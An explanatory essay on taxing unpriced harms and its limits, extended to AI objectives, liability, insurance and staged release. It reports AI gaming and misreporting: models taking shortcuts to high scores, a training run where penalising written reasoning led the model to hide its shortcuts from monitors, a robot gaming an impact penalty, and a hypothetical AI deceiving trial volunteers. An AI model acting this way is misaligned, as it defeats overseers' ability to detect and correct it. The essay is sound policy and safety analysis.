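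The local harm could easily outweigh the climate benefit, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a diesel car emits 20 grams less carbon dioxide per kilometre than a similar petrol car and 0.6 grams more nitrogen oxides. Over 15,000 kilometres a year, it saves 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth $57 at the EPA's $190 a tonne, and adds 9 kilograms of nitrogen oxides. Switching from petrol to diesel does net harm if a kilogram of nitrogen oxides causes more than about $6 of damage, and most European estimates for traffic are higher.

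Payments for destroying HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, encouraged factories to make the gas. Under the UN's carbon offset scheme, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a factory in a developing country could sell that many credits for destroying it. Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of refrigerant and 3 tonnes of HFC-23. Destroying the HFC-23 earns 35,100 credits, worth €351,000 at €10 each, and costs about €7,000, or €0.20 per credit. The legal scholar Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

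The scheme's designers saw the danger and limited credits to existing factories, up to a cap based on past production. Factories still had a reason to produce up to the cap and to run the process wastefully. Lambert Schneider found that two of them produced less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't earn credits for it. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found a more blatant pattern under a related scheme in Russia, where factories increased their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying them.

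This led to two harms that nobody charged the factories for. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, and European companies could use each credit to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide, even if the emissions reduction it represented never happened. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. A tax on HFC-23 emissions would have given factories the same reason to destroy the gas, and also a reason to produce less of it.

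Activities can also have unpriced benefits. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, cut the maximum sulphur content of ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues had estimated that the cut would reduce annual deaths from ship pollution from about 400,000 to about 250,000. But sulphur particles also reflect sunlight and brighten clouds over the ocean, which had offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. Estimates of the extra warming from the rule range from about 0.05°C to 0.16°C.

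The rule may still have been worthwhile, since it prevents so many deaths. But a regulator who taxed sulphur according to its health damage alone would have set the tax too high, because they should have subtracted the value of the cooling. Location also matters, because most of the deaths happen near coasts and ports, while sulphur released in mid-ocean brightens clouds with few people downwind. A rule that was strict near land and looser far out at sea would have kept more of the cooling and still prevented most of the deaths.

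### Whether partial pricing is worse than none

These cases could support a much broader objection to pricing harms. In *Liability regimes for AI* (2024), Erdil asked who should pay when a product makes a harm possible, such as a school shooting, for which the law could hold the shooter, the shop or the gun manufacturer liable. One reader objected that many external effects are impossible to calculate, so a liability scheme focuses too much on the few that look calculable. If the other effects are larger and point the opposite way, the scheme may leave society worse off than having no scheme. The reader gave the example of chatbots that influence an election. Nobody knows the dollar value of that influence, or even whether it is a cost or a benefit.

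Erdil accepted that this can happen but denied that it makes pricing a bad idea in general. He saw no reason to assume in advance that the unpriced effects are as large as the priced ones, and he thought people who suspect a large benefit should try to estimate it and pay for it. The reader replied with a hypothetical offer of $20 that comes with a rumour that might greatly help or greatly harm the listener's reputation. Few people would accept the offer because the rumour is neutral on average.

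In the straight-line example, a $30 tax gains society 30 × (best tax) − 450 dollars compared with no tax. If the best tax is $30, the gain is $450. If unpriced effects push the best tax down to $10, society loses $150, as in the table above. If they push it up to $50, the gain is $1,050. Because the formula is linear, the expected gain depends only on the average best tax. It therefore stays at $450 when unpriced effects are equally likely to push the best tax up or down from $30 by the same amount, however large. The rumour is a bad offer mainly because it adds a big risk to someone's life, whereas an election that chatbots might influence is at risk whether or not some other harm is taxed.

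The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a similar argument to defend following the textbook rule when regulators know nothing about how other markets affect their own. Lipsey objects that Ng's proof works only if the economy was fully efficient before something disturbed it. A real regulator starts from a tax that is already wrong in an economy full of other distortions, and has no grounds for assuming that the errors are centred on the textbook rate. Lipsey says that a regulator who truly knows nothing does best to leave things as they are.

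Real regulators usually know more than that. Evidence that a product does $30 of damage is a reason to expect the best tax to be near $30, and ignorance about everything else doesn't reduce that estimate to zero. So Erdil is right about the default. But the errors probably aren't symmetrical, because firms look for the cheapest way to avoid a tax, and a technique is often cheap because somebody else bears part of its cost.

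Suppose a third technique, C, costs $57, does $2 of priced harm and has no hidden effects. Its full cost of $59 is the lowest of the three. With the tax, the firm would pay $59 for C and $60 for A, but it still picks B at $57 because B's other $15 of harm is untaxed. The firm would go back to A if the regulator abolished the tax, but would choose C if the regulator kept the tax and barred B. The reader's worry is therefore most serious when firms have many possible substitutes that nobody has examined. Even then, it is usually better to deal with the bad substitute than to abolish the tax.

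### When an AI system faces the prices

An AI system that runs a factory or an investment fund would respond to taxes too, and a very capable one could consider far more alternatives than a human manager. Suppose 1% of possible techniques save money by shifting harm into a form that nobody prices. A manager who examines 10 techniques has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of these. A system that examines 1,000 is almost certain to find one, and if it chooses only by cost after tax, it will often pick that technique.

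Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem applies to any function that someone tries to maximise, so it isn't confined to economies. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to choosing abstract moral and political principles. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related and harsher result for AI systems that pursue an incomplete list of goals.

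In the model, a person cares about L features of the world and prefers more of each. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of these features. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one feature only by reducing another. Each feature also has a minimum value.

The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unlisted feature will be at its floor. If an unlisted feature were above its floor, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a listed one and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

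Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, but because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure the last two, so they tell the system to maximise the first two. The system might then behave as follows, with starting values chosen for illustration and none of the four allowed to fall below zero.

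| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score the system sees | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, because revenue and engagement start low and diversity is plentiful. It then continues past the best point while its score keeps rising. An evaluation at the midpoint would be entirely favourable.

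The floor of zero limits the damage here. The second theorem shows that when an unlisted feature can fall much further, full optimisation can push overall value below any given level. This holds for every incomplete list of goals and every method of optimising, provided that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each feature, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.

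A company that maximises profit after tax has an objective of this kind, and a harm with no price is a feature that objective leaves out. But the theorem also assumes that the machine pursues its objective to the limit and that nobody changes the objective. Ordinary firms stop when saving another dollar of tax would cost more than a dollar, and laws, rivals and customers constrain them well before that. Cheap, capable AI weakens the first limit by making savings less expensive to look for.

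The model also assumes that the machine is indifferent to everything its objective omits, which needn't be true of real AI systems. The security company Gray Swan tested how often 20 models took a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports rates from 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. So greater capability doesn't have to bring more cheating. But these tests count only the shortcuts their designers can recognise, and a company could still instruct a perfectly obedient model to minimise its tax bill.

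One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to hold every unlisted feature fixed. Any rise in the score is then a real improvement, but they admit it is hard to make a machine preserve a large and unknown set of features.

The other approach is to keep revising the list. At each step, the designers list the features where another unit of resources would add the most value. In the example, these are revenue and engagement quality at the start. By the midpoint, another unit would add the same value to any of the four features, so the designers should stop the system or change its goals. This approach guarantees improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its objective.

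A government that revises its taxes as new harms come to light is applying the second remedy, and the most worrying condition is speed. Governments took more than a decade to restrict diclofenac in cattle, and much longer to restrict leaded petrol. If AI systems can reorganise an industry in a few months, taxes revised at that pace will be out of date before they take effect.

### Charging for every side effect

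Some AI researchers have tried to get around the incomplete list by penalising a system for any large change it makes beyond its task. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed one version in 2017, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. It compares the likely future with the AI to the likely future if the AI had never existed, then subtracts a large penalty if the two differ too much. In economic terms, this is a tax on all unlisted changes, whether or not anyone has shown they are harmful.

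Even a crude penalty on all unlisted change can help. Suppose technique A has no side effects, B causes 15 units of unlisted change, all harmful, and C causes 20 harmless units, such as moved soil. If the regulator charges $0.25 per unit of change on top of the ordinary tax, A costs the firm $60, B costs $60.75 and C costs $64, so the firm stays with A. That is $1 worse for society than C but $12 better than B, and the regulator doesn't need to know what harm B causes. But the charge also discourages beneficial changes. An AI that cured a common disease would incur a large charge because the cure would change so much of the world.

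The choice of baseline also causes problems. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty measures how far the world differs from what would have happened without the robot, the robot can collect its reward and then reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

A more basic difficulty is that a penalty on change can only cover changes that appear in the system's description of the world. If that description leaves out tyre chemicals in creeks, the system can fill a creek with them without penalty. Alexander Turner and colleagues avoid part of this problem with "attainable utility preservation", which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals, even arbitrary ones, since breaking things tends to close off options. In 2020 they found that a single randomly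 generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a complicated computer game. But a chemical that kills salmon may not affect the AI's own options, so this penalty could miss it too.

More recent work gives such penalties a smaller role. Aran Nayebi's 2025 design for AI agents that people can reliably correct has five separate goals, in order of priority: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, keep impact low and do the task. Low impact works more like a limit than a price, because success at the task can't make up for exceeding it. This prevents the agent from accepting the penalty whenever the task is valuable enough, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring impact.

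### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for evidence of cheating. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) shows what can happen when a penalty falls on that evidence. It examined a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

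*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its answers that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects an equal increase in actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

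In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which may have come from other parts of the training. This was also one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Cheng points out that Google's models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make them more prone to this problem.

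Even so, the result is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Regulators of other industries could adopt a similar rule. If a government fines companies for each problem recorded in their internal safety logs, employees will soon record fewer problems. The government would do better to charge companies for the harm itself and not for what they log, so that the logs remain useful for finding harm.

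### Signs of displacement

A regulator can't measure a harm it hasn't identified, but it can look for signs that firms are avoiding a price instead of reducing harm. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Firms cut the priced harm far more cheaply than engineers expected | Technique B | A real saving, like the cheaper rail freight that helped American power plants cut sulphur |
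| Results are better in official tests than in ordinary use | Diesel cars | Ordinary use is more demanding |
| A waste product increases when payments for destroying it begin | HFC-23 | Demand for the main product rose |
| Sales of a substitute rise as sales of the taxed product fall | Diesel replacing petrol | The substitute is harmless |
| People report fewer problems, but other evidence of them doesn't fall | Google's training run | The other evidence has a different cause |

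The most useful checks are measurements that the firm doesn't control and that don't affect its tax bill. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues used air samples to estimate that global emissions of HFC-23 had reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Reported cuts in China and India had implied that emissions fell by almost 90% between 2014 and 2017, so a regulator that relied on the reports would have thought the problem nearly solved.

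Sales figures can give a rough estimate of φ. If a tax cuts sales of a product by 30 units, and sales of a substitute rise by 24 units more than in similar places without the tax, φ is about 0.8. The regulator can then work out how harmful the substitute would have to be for the tax to backfire. With a $30 tax, that threshold is a little under $19 of harm per unit. Toxicologists can test whether substitutes exceed it, starting with the one whose sales have grown the most.

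If the tests show serious harm, the best response is to tax the substitute too. If nobody can measure its harm well enough to set that tax, the regulator can restrict the substitute or lower the original tax to D − φE. Lowering the tax is the least attractive option because it also weakens the incentive to find something like technique C.

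## Covering harms nobody has identified yet

Some harms will stay off the regulator's list however hard people look for them. Four instruments can at least partly cover harms that nobody has identified. Strict liability makes a firm pay for whatever damage later appears. Compulsory insurance turns that possible bill into a premium the firm pays now. An assurance bond is money the firm deposits before it starts and gets back as the activity proves harmless. Under staged release, a product goes to a limited group first, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release.

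### Strict liability

Victims of an undiscovered harm could rarely show that a firm was careless, because even a reasonable firm wouldn't take precautions against something nobody has thought of. Under strict liability, they don't have to show carelessness. Courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that it should apply to frontier AI.

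The rule affects a firm's decisions only to the extent that the firm expects to pay. Suppose a product will do $1 billion of damage in 30 years. The firm has $400 million in assets, the victims have a 25% chance of proving the cause, and the firm discounts future costs at 7% a year. The firm then treats the damage as a cost of about $13 million today. At a social discount rate of 2%, the same damage has a present value of $552 million, about 42 times as much. Weak proof accounts for a factor of 4, limited assets for 2.5, and the firm's higher discount rate for about 4.2.

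In most of the earlier cases, it would have been hard to prove who was responsible. For 30 years, people who saw salmon dying in creeks did not know whom to blame. An Indian family that lost someone to a disease carried by dogs could hardly have traced the death back through vultures and cattle to the maker of a painkiller. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of American newsrooms, which closed because of some mixture of online advertising, new business models and social media algorithms, so it is unclear who should sue whom, or for what.

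Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that liability can't cover some harms from AI, for similar reasons. Nobody is likely to win damages for misinformation that chatbots spread before an election. If a company publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading companies then rush and take less care, no court will trace a later accident back to the publication. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and governments can often exempt themselves from liability.

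Even so, Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had described it as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say. Liability also doesn't require an official to know which precautions work, which is an advantage for harms that are sudden, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for.

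### Charging for near misses

The worst AI accidents would cause more damage than anyone could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm lies in such disasters, so a developer that expects to pay only for smaller accidents will be far too careless. He proposes charging developers for the disaster in advance, through punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that something much worse could easily have happened.

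One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that the system will harm people to reach its goal. A more capable system with the same flaw might do so on a much larger scale.

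If U is the expected harm from the disaster and m is the chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive award should be U/m. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, so U is $1 billion. If m is 10%, the award should be $10 billion. The developer then pays $1 billion on average, the same as the expected harm.

If near misses are rarer, the award has to be larger. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would be $100 billion, which could bankrupt the developer, and the part it couldn't pay would not deter it. If the disaster would come without any near miss, there is no earlier event to charge for, as Weil acknowledges.

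Developers could also prevent near misses without making a disaster less likely. Suppose a filter catches clumsy deception but not skilful deception. It reduces the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1%, which cuts the developer's expected bill from $1 billion to $100 million, but the chance of disaster stays the same. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He said the award should therefore depend heavily on elasticity, meaning how much the risk of disaster falls when a developer prevents more of the smaller harm. An accident that such a filter could have prevented would then lead to only a small award.

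A court would have to estimate that elasticity, as well as the size and probability of a disaster that has never happened. American courts would also struggle to make such awards under existing law. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and $10 billion on top of $10 million in compensation is 1,000 times. Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses, because revealing one would cost them more than revealing anything else. And because a court can charge only for a disaster that someone has imagined, the proposal suits dangers that people can describe but not measure, and does much less for those nobody has thought of.

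### Compulsory insurance

A firm with few assets can ignore a large liability, but an insurer that takes it over cannot. If the law requires insurance, the firm pays for the risk through an annual premium, which it can reduce by being safer. Liability has to come first because without it the insurer has nothing to pay, so insurance doesn't make companies bear their costs, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out to Californian policymakers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*.

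*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applies this idea to dangerous virus research. In 2012, scientists published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters hoped the work would improve vaccines, while critics feared an accident would start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for such work and commissioned a study, which quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

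Farquhar and colleagues proposed adding the expected harm to the cost of each grant. Scientists on the funding panel would judge scientific merit, as they do now, and compare it with the full cost.

Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a grant of $1 million a year should count as $101 million. If the laboratory can answer the same question with a weakened virus and make an accident ten times less likely, the expected harm falls by $90 million a year, so few panels would fund the original version.

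They suggest two ways to set the price. One is to make laboratories strictly liable and require them to insure. Strict liability matters because it can be impossible to prove who was negligent. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright, a research site in England. Nobody could show that a particular party was at fault, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost. Insurance matters because universities often cover their own accidents and couldn't pay for a pandemic. An insurer also has a reason to estimate the risk well, because it loses money if it sets the premium too low.

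The other way is for a public body to estimate the risk and charge the laboratory directly. This works even when no court could assign blame, for instance if terrorists used a published method. The official study found that the risk from misuse was at least as large as the risk from accidents. But nobody at the public body would lose money by getting the estimate wrong, and laboratories would lobby for a low one. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, left open who should make the assessments and whether other countries, which share the risk, should receive some of the money.

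Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a laboratory reports a near miss, so that laboratories keep reporting them. But then premiums can't reflect some of the best evidence about a laboratory's risk.

Insurance premiums can make up only a small part of the $100 million. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that no firm can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. A fair premium for that much cover against this pandemic is $200,000 a year, or 0.2% of the right price. The public body would have to charge the other $99.8 million. Trout has suggested a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would charge premiums for disasters too large for private insurers.

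### What insurers can price

Insurers do better with dangers they have thought of. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurance premiums to work out how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. They expected it about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest official estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

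Insurers do much worse with harms they didn't expect. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2020, life insurers coped with Covid because their models included pandemics, but business-interruption insurers hadn't expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

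Insurance can compensate the victims of a harm nobody foresaw, as it did in 2001, but it does little to prevent that harm. The insurer charges nothing for a danger it hasn't imagined, so the premium gives the firm no reason to avoid it. An insurer could add a surcharge for new technology, but if every firm pays the same surcharge, it doesn't reward the safer ones.

### The nuclear scheme and its cap

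The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance under the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how it works now:

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
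2. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

After a severe release, victims don't have to show that anyone was careless, and they know where the money will come from. The insurers' most expensive accident so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which they paid about $71 million. Every owner pays for a large accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how well the others run theirs.

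The cap weakens the price, though. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It involved three reactors, and liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. The prospect of losing its plant gives the owner a strong reason to be careful, but it would pay only a small share of the public's losses. Critics call the cap a subsidy, and supporters reply that nobody would build reactors without it.

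The owners don't have to set the $15 billion aside, either. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so full payment could take more than six years. Farquhar and colleagues object that the whole industry therefore carries a large uninsured risk. They suggest catastrophe bonds instead, in which investors put up the money in advance, earn interest and lose their capital if the disaster happens.

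### What insurers offered for AI in 2025 and 2026

AI has no equivalent scheme. In 2025 most business policies didn't mention AI at all, so coverage depended on their general wording. Trout reported that brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the AI mishaps seen so far, such as a chatbot inventing facts. But almost all of them excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover many of the disasters that worry AI researchers. They also limited the payment for any single claim.

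A few insurers began to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when a chatbot performs much worse than expected. Such policies mostly protect the business that uses the AI, and strangers benefit only if the business is liable to them.

Other insurers were pulling back from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. In September most policies still didn't mention AI, which left claims open to dispute, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. By November exclusions were spreading through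 general and professional liability policies, and Lucas (2026) warned in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most customers hadn't checked their policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion in insurance policies could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Almost every business now uses some AI, so it is hard to say which accidents AI caused.

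Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build a market for AI insurance so that businesses adopt AI faster. Faster adoption isn't obviously good if the risk falls on strangers. A rich company that can't get insurance has to cover the losses itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. Insurers' retreat does more damage when the company is poor, because its victims then can't get compensation from anyone.

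The largest AI developers are no longer poor. Trout asked in 2025 whether a $20 billion bill would bankrupt AI developers. It clearly would not have bankrupted Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but it plausibly would have bankrupted most of the start-ups. Anthropic was the start-up most likely to survive such a bill, and it has since sold shares worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. But Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company warned in its filing for that sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

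Trout therefore proposes making the leading developers insure against catastrophes and leaving ordinary accidents to the market. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since it would still bear the risk itself, but developers could own an insurer jointly. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues for such a mutual insurer, which would set safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani co-founded the company where Trout works, so both have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Still, a joint insurer would give each developer a reason to watch the others, as the nuclear scheme does, and developers know more than any outside insurer about what might go wrong. But they also share an interest in not looking for risks whose discovery would cost them all money.

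### Assurance bonds

*A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), by Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings, proposes that a firm deposit money before it starts something new. The deposit equals the best current estimate of the worst damage the firm could do, and it earns interest. If the firm later shows that the worst case is less bad than estimated, it gets part of the deposit back. If damage occurs, the deposit pays for repairs and compensation.

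Requiring a deposit moves the burden of proof from the victims to the firm. It also gives the firm a reason to find out how much harm its product could do, whereas under liability alone, a firm already selling its product may prefer not to know. Suppose the deposit is $10 million, and the account pays 3% a year while the firm could earn 10% elsewhere. The deposit then costs the firm $700,000 a year. If a $1 million study shows that the worst case is only $4 million, the firm gets $6 million back and saves $420,000 a year, so the study pays for itself in under two and a half years.

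A firm can't escape a deposit it has already paid by going bankrupt, and the money is there even if the damage appears after the firm has closed. But someone has to choose the amount. A worst-case estimate can include only the cases people have imagined, so for a completely unknown harm the figure is a guess. Large deposits also keep out small firms that can't raise the money, even if their products are safe. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), Jason Shogren and colleagues warned that a government holding the money might find excuses to keep it.

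The United States has used a version of this system for coal mining since 1977. Before digging, a company must post a bond large enough for the state to restore the land if the company doesn't. The company can recover 60% of the bond after refilling and regrading the site, more once plants are growing, and the rest after at least five years, or ten in dry regions. This gives companies a reason to finish the job, and inspectors can easily see whether they have.

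The system fails when the money isn't there or isn't enough. Some states let financially strong coal companies promise the money instead of depositing it. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion in these promises outstanding. At the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, the operator left in 1992 while acid and metals were leaking into a river. The state held a bond of less than $10 million, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. The bond covered the damage officials expected from a mine, but the water pollution was far worse.

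Deciding when to return the deposit is harder when nobody knows what harm to look for. An inspector can check for grass on a refilled mine, but no inspection can show that a chemical has no unknown effects, so the regulator can only wait. For CFCs, it would have had to hold the deposit for about 40 years to still have it when the first warning came in 1974. At 7% a year, the makers would have lost earnings equal to 2.8 times the deposit, and they would surely have persuaded officials to return it sooner.

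### Staged release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer and a regulator who honestly disagree about how dangerous a new AI system is. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal whether the system is harmful, but it also does more damage if the system is harmful. The developer gains from every user and bears little of the damage to others.

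A simple example has two periods of equal importance and a system with 100 million potential users. Each user gains $10 per period, which the developer collects through the price. Society thinks there is a 20% chance that each user causes $100 of harm to other people per period, so the expected harm is $20 per user. The developer privately puts the chance at 4%, so it expects only $4 of harm. The chance that a test reveals the truth is the square root of the share of potential users who take part, so a test on 16% of them has a 40% chance of revealing it. If the test reveals nothing, the system is still too risky to release in the second period.

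One possible policy is to tax the harm after it happens. The developer expects to pay $4 per user and earn $10, so it releases the system to everyone immediately. By society's estimate, this loses $1 billion in the first period. Everyone then learns how harmful the system is, and there is an 80% chance of a $1 billion gain in the second period. The expected loss over the two periods is $200 million.

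Charging $20 per user in advance works better. The developer loses $10 on each early user, but it will still run a test to find out whether it can sell to everyone later. Because it is confident of a good result, it tests on about 23 million people, more than the 16 million that would be best by society's estimate.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods |
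|---|---|---|
| Tax on harm after it happens | 100 million | −$200 million |
| Tax of $20 per user in advance | 23 million | $154 million |
| Limit of 16 million, then approve or withdraw | 16 million | $160 million |
| Permanent ban | None | $0 |

The regulator could get exactly 16 million users by raising the advance tax to $22, but for a developer who thinks the chance of harm is 8%, the right tax is $21.50. The regulator can't see what either developer believes, and if it asks, each has a reason to exaggerate its worry to get the lower rate.

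The two-stage rule avoids this problem. If the regulator expects the system to do more good than harm, it allows full release. Otherwise it limits the number of users in the first period, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal depending on the results. Every developer in the example wants more users than the limit allows, so they all stop at 16 million whatever they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this rule produces the best outcome in their model. A tax can match that outcome only if the tax jumps sharply when the developer departs from the right number of users, which makes it work like a limit.

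In this example the advance tax falls only $6 million short, so the case against it is weak. The case against charging afterwards is much stronger, and limited liability adds to it. If the developer can't pay more than the $10 it earns from each user, it expects to pay only $2 per user even if it shares society's fears, so it releases the system to everyone.

The model uses society's beliefs to evaluate every policy, but the developer could be right. If the true chance of harm is 4%, immediate release is worth $1.56 billion and the two-stage rule only $480 million. Regulators who habitually overestimate the chance of harm would therefore impose large losses that nobody sees.

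Staged release already exists in practice. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on limited numbers of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have copied it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group first to learn about the risks.

### What a limited release can miss

A small test can miss a rare harm. If 10,000 people try a product and none is injured, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, an injury rate above about 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million users, that rate would still mean about 30,000 injuries. A test can also miss a harm because nobody recognises it. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users, and they seemed to like it.

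Some harms appear only at full scale. A chatbot that nudges 10,000 voters won't change a national election, and people who study those voters may see nothing unusual. A trial of CFC spray cans in one city would have shown no damage to the ozone layer, because the damage depends on how much gas reaches the stratosphere in total. Other harms take too long to show up in a test. A regulator can make the test larger or longer, but that exposes more people before the regulator learns anything, and eventually the test is no different from a release.

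The method also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the product. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues treat the first decision as final. The regulator should then allow the release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. In the example, the benefit is $10 and the expected harm is $20, so the regulator should forbid the release, even though there is an 80% chance that the system is harmless.

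### Harm that nobody can undo

All four instruments get weaker when the damage is permanent.

| | What it does before the harm | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Threatens a bill the firm may never pay | Pays victims up to the firm's assets |
| Compulsory insurance | Charges for dangers the insurer has imagined | Pays victims up to the policy limit |
| Assurance bond | Charges for tying up the deposit | Pays out the deposit |
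| Staged release | Limits how many people or places are exposed | Stops further harm if the product can be withdrawn |

Only staged release can keep an unforeseen harm small, so it should come first where it is possible. Other tools, such as bonds and liability, can then cover harms that the early stages missed. For a small firm, a bond is the most reliable of these because the money is set aside in advance, while liability may be enough for a rich firm. But money cannot bring back an extinct species, and a large enough disaster may leave no court to award compensation.

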